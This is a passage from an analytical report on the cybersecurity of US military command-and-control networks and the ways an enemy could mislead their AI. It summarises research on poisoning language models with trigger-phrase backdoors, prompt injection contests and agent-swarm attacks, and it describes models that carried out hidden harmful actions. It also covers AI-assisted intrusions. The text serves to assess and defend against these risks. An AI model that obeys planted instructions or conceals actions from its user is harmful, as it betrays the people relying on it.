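No public, independent source appears to confirm that the Army has fixed everything in the memo. GAO reported that after the exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's testers still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the tasks for later events. The Army is also still expanding the software. In October it awarded $93.6 million to nine companies to build more NGC2 applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

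### What the Pentagon's testers found

DOT&E supported more than 70 cyber assessments in fiscal 2025, many of them during military exercises. Its red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. That is encouraging, but DOT&E also wrote that the teams need more resources, which may explain some of the difficulty.

In long-running campaigns, the assessments' red teams also used footholds at commands around the world to target activity in other regions. Teams tested physical security in nine missions and, at several facilities, found weaknesses that would let an intruder walk in and then reach the network.

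These exercises cannot show how well a headquarters would fight after a serious attack, because commands allowed only controlled, low-impact effects to avoid disrupting their training. The assessments did expose gaps in how units report incidents and share intelligence about them. Those gaps can leave one headquarters unaware of an attack that another has already detected.

During the year, DOT&E produced six assessment reports on the Joint Fires Network, the Pacific targeting network. It said the reports identified potential vulnerabilities early enough for the developers to start fixing them. The public summary does not describe these vulnerabilities or state whether the network could survive a determined attack.

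DOT&E's figures for weapons and other military systems are less reassuring. It judged the survivability of 12 in fiscal 2025.

| Verdict | Systems |
|---|---|
| Survivable | 6 |
| Partly survivable | 2 |
| Not survivable | 4 |

Half of the 12 systems passed, compared with 30 per cent over the previous nine years. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the shortfalls. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend, and the mix of systems tested changes from year to year.

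Many programmes also test late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer of the largest programmes had completed cyber assessments before key decisions than in the previous year. Of 19 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes, only four had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. A programme that finds a flaw after production starts has less time and money to fix it.

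The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has shrunk since the defence secretary ordered it in May 2025 to cut staff and drop work that the law did not require. A year later GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). For example, DOT&E wrote in its annual report that in August 2025 it had too few people to observe a cyber assessment of the Pentagon's cloud-based office software. Fewer tests would be a loss, because DOT&E had earlier found that commands almost always do better when it assesses them again.

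### Zero trust and segmentation

Older networks concentrate their defences at the edge and largely trust whoever is inside. Zero trust is a design that checks every user, device and request, including those already inside the network. If an officer's tablet asks for a list of targets, the system would work roughly like this:

1. It confirms the officer's identity, usually with more than a password.
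2. It checks that the tablet is registered and its software is up to date.
3. It checks whether the officer's job requires that list.
4. It grants access to the list for a limited time, without opening the rest of the database.
5. It records what happens, and withdraws access if the behaviour looks wrong.

Segmentation divides the network into zones and controls what may pass between them. A weather application, for example, might be allowed only to send forecasts to the planning software. An intruder who took over the weather application would have to break through another barrier to reach the targeting data. But JADC2's users want data to cross these boundaries quickly, and each permitted crossing is a possible route for an attacker.

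After 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* concluded that even a partial implementation of zero trust could improve protection if well-trained people ran the defences.

The Pentagon wants to reach its "target level" of zero trust by the end of fiscal 2027, less than a year away. GAO found in July that more weapon programmes were using zero trust principles than the year before, but most still had no strategy for adopting them. Some said they predated the requirement or had no network connection. The Pentagon has not yet issued separate guidance for weapon systems. Four of the 24 business IT programmes in GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) also had no plan to meet the deadline.

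Zero trust also depends on reliable identity checks. In fiscal 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared IT, connected the Army, Navy and Air Force identity services to a central hub on the unclassified network. The agency did not fund operational tests of these services that year and has no plans to fund tests of the hub or its classified counterpart. DOT&E therefore could not judge how well the services would survive an attack.

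When jamming cuts the link to the central identity server, a tablet can either refuse access, which locks out soldiers in the middle of a battle, or rely on permission it received earlier. If that permission lasted 12 hours, for example, a unit cut off for a day would lose its tools halfway through. If it lasted 72 hours, the unit could keep working, but an enemy who captured one of its tablets could also keep using it, because the message cancelling that tablet's access might not arrive.

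A local identity server lets the unit cancel a lost tablet's access itself. But the server needs protection and an up-to-date list of users, and the enemy may capture it too. Axios did not report whether login checks contributed to the connection problems at Fort Irwin. Some soldiers there kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use the tablets. An earlier version had made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders had the vendors redesign it to need only one login, with other checks running in the background.

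### One new system or many old ones?

Supporters of common software reasonably argue that it makes security flaws easier to fix. Old systems often need their own specialists and repairs, and a known flaw can stay open for years. With a shared platform, engineers can fix a flaw once and send the correction to everyone, while one security team monitors the platform. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that building the whole system before taking it apart for security scans "would take forever".

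The counterargument is that one flaw could then expose everyone. Suppose ten separate systems each perform one function, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. If a common platform replaces them, the chance of a successful attack might fall to 2 per cent, but an attack would stop all ten functions. The average loss would fall from one function a year to 0.2, but the chance of losing all ten in the same year would rise from one in ten billion to one in fifty.

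Those figures are invented, and they make the old systems look better than they are, because systems that are joined by gateways or use the same commercial parts are not truly independent. Still, the figures show why routine security statistics may not settle the argument. An enemy might save its best attack for the first night of a war, when everything could fail together.

The Army has kept some variety by testing Anduril's software with the 4th Infantry Division and a Lockheed Martin version with the 25th, while aiming to give both the same data capabilities. This reduces the danger if the two products share little code and can be updated separately. Common software is probably the better choice for daily use, provided the Army releases updates in stages and keeps a simpler means of command that doesn't depend on the same platform.

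### Encryption and AI-assisted hacking

Military links rely on encryption to keep messages secret and to prove that an order or software update came from the right sender. In early December 2026, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

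Because the discoveries are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether they affect military radios, some of which use different encryption from commercial products. If they do, an enemy might be able to read traffic it recorded earlier or, more dangerously in battle, forge an order. New software can fix an application fairly quickly, but radios and satellites with encryption built into their hardware may take years to replace. A gateway that still accepts the old encryption would also leave a weak point in the network.

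AI is also reducing the human work needed for intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, but models have become much more capable since then.

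That campaign was espionage against organisations with ordinary internet connections, and a closed military network is harder to reach. But JADC2 still has many applications and gateways for an automated attacker to search, and defenders have less time to repair a flaw once it becomes known. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. DOT&E wants its red teams to have AI-enhanced tools and more experts in AI-based attack and defence. Until they do, a network that keeps the red teams out may still be vulnerable to a better-equipped enemy.

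## Can an enemy mislead the AI without cutting the network?

In January 2022 Hoehn told Congress that the Pentagon had concentrated on how to structure JADC2's data and had not discussed how it would keep that data valid and secure. Bad data could lead an algorithm to recommend targets that waste expensive munitions. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has since acknowledged that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide AI security policy covering threats including model tampering, instructions hidden in text, and attacks through suppliers.

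### Four ways to mislead a model

An enemy has four main routes, which need very different kinds of access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to add or change training data before the model is finished | "Make sense": the model learns a fault that may not show for months |
| Adversarial input | Control over something a sensor will see, and usually some knowledge of the model | Between "sense" and "make sense": the camera works, but the model misreads the picture |
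| Hidden instructions | A document or message that a language model will read | "Make sense", and also "act" if the model can send messages or start tasks |
| Decoys and false reports | Something to show a sensor, or somebody to deceive | "Sense": the information is false before any AI handles it |

Adversarial inputs work because an image model sorts pictures by statistical patterns, some of which people don't notice. Markings on a missile launcher might make the model classify it as a lorry, while a person looking at the same picture still sees a launcher.

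An enemy can also mislead a language model by hiding instructions in the documents it processes, a technique called prompt injection. The model receives both its user's request and the documents as text. It is trained to follow the request and treat the documents as information, but it can confuse the two. If a captured document contains an instruction to leave a unit out of the summary, for instance, the model may follow it.

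Decoys such as inflatable tanks can fool people as well as AI, but shared software lets the mistake spread further. One false detection can appear on every headquarters' map within seconds, then in an intelligence summary and an ally's database. A planner who sees all three may take them for separate confirmations.

### Three reports or one?

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one in ten suspicious objects in an area is a missile launcher, so the odds that a new one is a launcher are 1 to 9. A report that calls it a launcher is five times as likely if it really is one, so each report multiplies the odds by 5. After three reports:

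odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 9

probability = 125 ÷ (125 + 9) = about 93 per cent

The calculation is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make errors in the others more likely. If all three repeat a single feed, the system has one piece of evidence and should multiply by 5 only once, which gives odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 per cent. Of every 100 objects with this evidence, about 64 would not be launchers, yet software that counted the copies separately would give each object a 93 per cent probability of being one.

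Even 36 per cent is too high if an enemy may have corrupted the feed. The factor of 5 assumes an uncorrupted sensor that reports a launcher half the time when there is one and a tenth of the time when there isn't. An enemy who controls the feed makes it report a launcher every time, whether or not there is one.

| What the system knows | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 93% |
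| Three copies of one report from a trusted feed | 36% |
| Three copies, and a 10% chance that the enemy controls the feed | 24% |
| Three copies, and the enemy certainly controls the feed | 10% |

The system must track where its data came from, which engineers call provenance. Each report needs a record of its sensor and time, and each summary must keep the records of everything that went into it. Fusion software can then count copies of the same report only once. If somebody later discovers that a feed was corrupt, the software can also find and withdraw the conclusions that relied on that feed.

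Preserving provenance records is difficult across JADC2's mixture of old and new systems. A gateway may drop the records when it translates a message, and an intelligence agency may remove them to protect a source. A language model that condenses 20 reports into a paragraph can omit or mix up which report supplied which fact. Provenance also does little against a good decoy, because a properly signed photograph can show an inflatable launcher. The decoy may also look real in a second camera's images, so a different kind of sensor, such as radar, is usually more useful.

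### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned training samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and Rando's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

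The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the phrase, then produce gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

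The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a finished model. Poisoned examples trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Whether the attack worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when the latter grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Some of this carries over to military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build tools on their models. Those models are trained partly on the public web, where an enemy could easily publish 250 documents but might struggle to get them past a company's filters. Military fine-tuning data is harder to reach. But Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors,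 whom an enemy could infiltrate, and a breach like those described in the previous section might also provide access.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that an enemy could plant a useful military fault. A commander would notice gibberish and stop using the tool, so an attacker would want a believable error at a chosen moment, and would have to get the trigger into the model's input at that moment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their faults would survive realistic safety training. Another fault they planted made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. They studied only language models, so their result is weak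 evidence about software that picks out vehicles in drone footage.

### How often do hidden instructions work?

Tests of hidden instructions are closer to how a headquarters might use a language model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that 13 leading models were handling. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and hid it from the user. The lowest success rate was 0.5 per cent of attempts, against Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest was 8.5 per cent, against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

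The organisers call these figures an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the model's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An enemy would rarely know as much about a classified system, but could try more than once. If 200 planted documents each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and 200 unusual documents might attract attention, but a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when a model reads thousands of reports a day.

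Newer models resist people much better, so Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used AI as the attacker. The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios and gave 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 tries at each. The agents had to make the target model use a tool that had nothing to do with its task. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the targets held out in these shares of the scenarios:

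| Target model | Within 150 tries | Within the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Three weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. A military that tests its software only against an older, weaker attacker could therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

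The last three models in the table have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. US forces are unlikely to use these Chinese models, but a unit cut off from the cloud needs a model that runs on its own server, and an open-weight model is an obvious choice. An enemy could download the same model the unit uses and practice attacking it in private. The agents in the experiment got a score after each try, which an enemy without a copy of the model would struggle to get from a closed military network.

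The conditions also favoured the attacker. The team switched off the Gemini models' outside defences and asked for harmless actions, which a model's caution about doing damage would not block. A real order to delete a target list might look more suspicious.

How well an AI resists attack also depends heavily on its task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since superseded, resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding test. When it operated programs through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. This matters for the "swivel chair" problem, because an AI that reads one screen and types into another would be a tempting way to connect old military systems without rebuilding them.

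For JADC2, a false answer may do more harm than stolen data. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials on models that process industrial documents for procurement, maintenance and similar work. Instructions meant to falsify the output worked best, with success rates from 74 per cent in procurement to 97 per cent in predictive maintenance. Military logistics uses similar documents, and a false maintenance forecast could ground airworthy aircraft.

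An attack can do damage even if the model doesn't obey it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that mostly covers older or smaller models, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. The attacks also made models worse at their assigned tasks, with GPT-4o-mini's completion score falling from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent.

### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

The sceptical case is strongest for image models. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the think tank RAND examined attacks designed to hide objects from military AI. They concluded that many were infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much about the model and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed to established techniques that do not exploit the AI, such as camouflage nets, which work whichever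 model the enemy has installed.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the AI. In the field, a drone sees a painted pattern through dust and from an angle the attacker did not choose. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says an attacker who already has access to a network may find it easier to hack the AI's software than to exploit the mathematics of its model.

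RAND's conclusion is less convincing for today's language models, which its study of hidden objects did not cover. An image attack has to work despite weather and distance, but text reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker also doesn't need the model's internal numbers. The contestants and AI agents in the 2026 tests succeeded by trying different wordings and watching what happened. Attackers also need less expertise than before, because an AI can now do much of the searching.

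Getting malicious input to the model remains the main obstacle. A model that reads only signed reports from US sensors is hard to reach, but one that summarises captured papers, intercepted messages or social media reads text that the enemy wrote, and intelligence staffs need that material. Hidden instructions are therefore probably a practical threat wherever JADC2 connects a language model to outside text. There is much less evidence that an enemy could reliably hide vehicles from image models.

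### The fragility trap

AI might weaken command even if nobody tampers with it. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control*, warn of a "fragility trap", in which handing command functions to AI makes the whole system more brittle. They argue that training data is scarce because the events that matter most to a commander, such as a surprise attack, are rare, and nobody has data from future wars. Simulations can fill the gap, but they contain their designers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

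When the enemy does something new, the model may fit it into a familiar category and confidently recommend the wrong response. The faster a force acts on these recommendations, the less time anyone has to notice the mistake. The paper compares this to stock-market "flash crashes", in which automated trading moved too quickly for people to intervene. Frequent retraining may not help, because the new data can have the same gap as the old.

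This argument rests on theory and analogy, not an experiment, and it predates current language models, which can reason about situations far outside any list of trained categories. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people also misjudge surprises. Human planners made the plan that failed in the October 2020 war game, and they assumed they would have information. The useful comparison is therefore between the same headquarters with and without AI, and Simpson and colleagues measure neither.

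The argument is more persuasive about errors that happen together, a danger that AI shares with other widely used software. A hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred officers will make different ones. A model that is 99 per cent accurate will make about 20 errors when it assesses 2,000 targets. A force can survive those errors much more easily if they are scattered than if they all happen at the same time and place.

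Simpson and colleagues accept that full AI control may be right against incoming hypersonic missiles, because the consequences of doing nothing would be so severe, but they think a decision to launch such missiles needs context more than speed. They consider AI that interprets data less risky than AI that makes decisions, partly because several specialised algorithms are unlikely to miss the same thing. But as the launcher example shows, algorithms that draw on the same corrupted feed can all be wrong together.

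The paper proposes stressing the system deliberately. A "chaos team" would look for extreme scenarios in which the AI fails, and developers would retrain it to handle even harsher ones. That is sensible in a simulator. But the paper also calls for the system to learn from operations, which in war are partly shaped by the enemy. Unless somebody checks the new data, an opponent could teach the AI over several weeks that a certain movement is harmless, then use that movement to attack.

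### Red teams, cyber defence and human review

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, developed defences for AI models and public tools for testing them. These tools let developers compare defences under the same attacks, but a defence that stops known attacks may fail against an opponent who studies it and adapts.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a newer programme, is meant to bring the tests closer to combat by building a model red team for AI. DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. He also says that nobody has a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

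The test plan addresses several of RAND's doubts. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the targets include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information about the target, which should show how much their success depends on inside knowledge. But a vehicle and a drone are much simpler than a command network in which one model's output becomes another's input.

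Ordinary cyber defence protects against several of these routes, since an intruder who cannot reach the training data or the sensor feed cannot alter them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. It does not stop a decoy, or a sentence an enemy has planted in a document the system is supposed to read.

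The safest defence against hidden instructions is to limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. A model that summarises captured documents does not need permission to change a target list. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should not rely only on making the model more resistant. These limits make an AI agent less convenient, because much of its appeal is that it can read a report and act on it without waiting for somebody to approve each step.

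That leaves human review, which the Pentagon says it will keep. A reviewer can catch a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher, provided the screen shows both the original picture and the label. A written summary gives the reviewer much less to check. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, successful attacks often left a normal-looking answer on the screen, and the organisers thought the full logs were too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Simpson and colleagues say that a stated confidence of 99 per cent may also encourage commanders to take more risks.

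Time also limits how carefully people can check targets. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work takes 83 hours, which would cancel much of the speed that JADC2 is supposed to provide. A headquarters could reserve careful checks for strikes near civilians or decisions that might widen the war, and accept quicker ones for a tank in open country. But an enemy who learned this rule would put its decoys in open country, where they would get less scrutiny.
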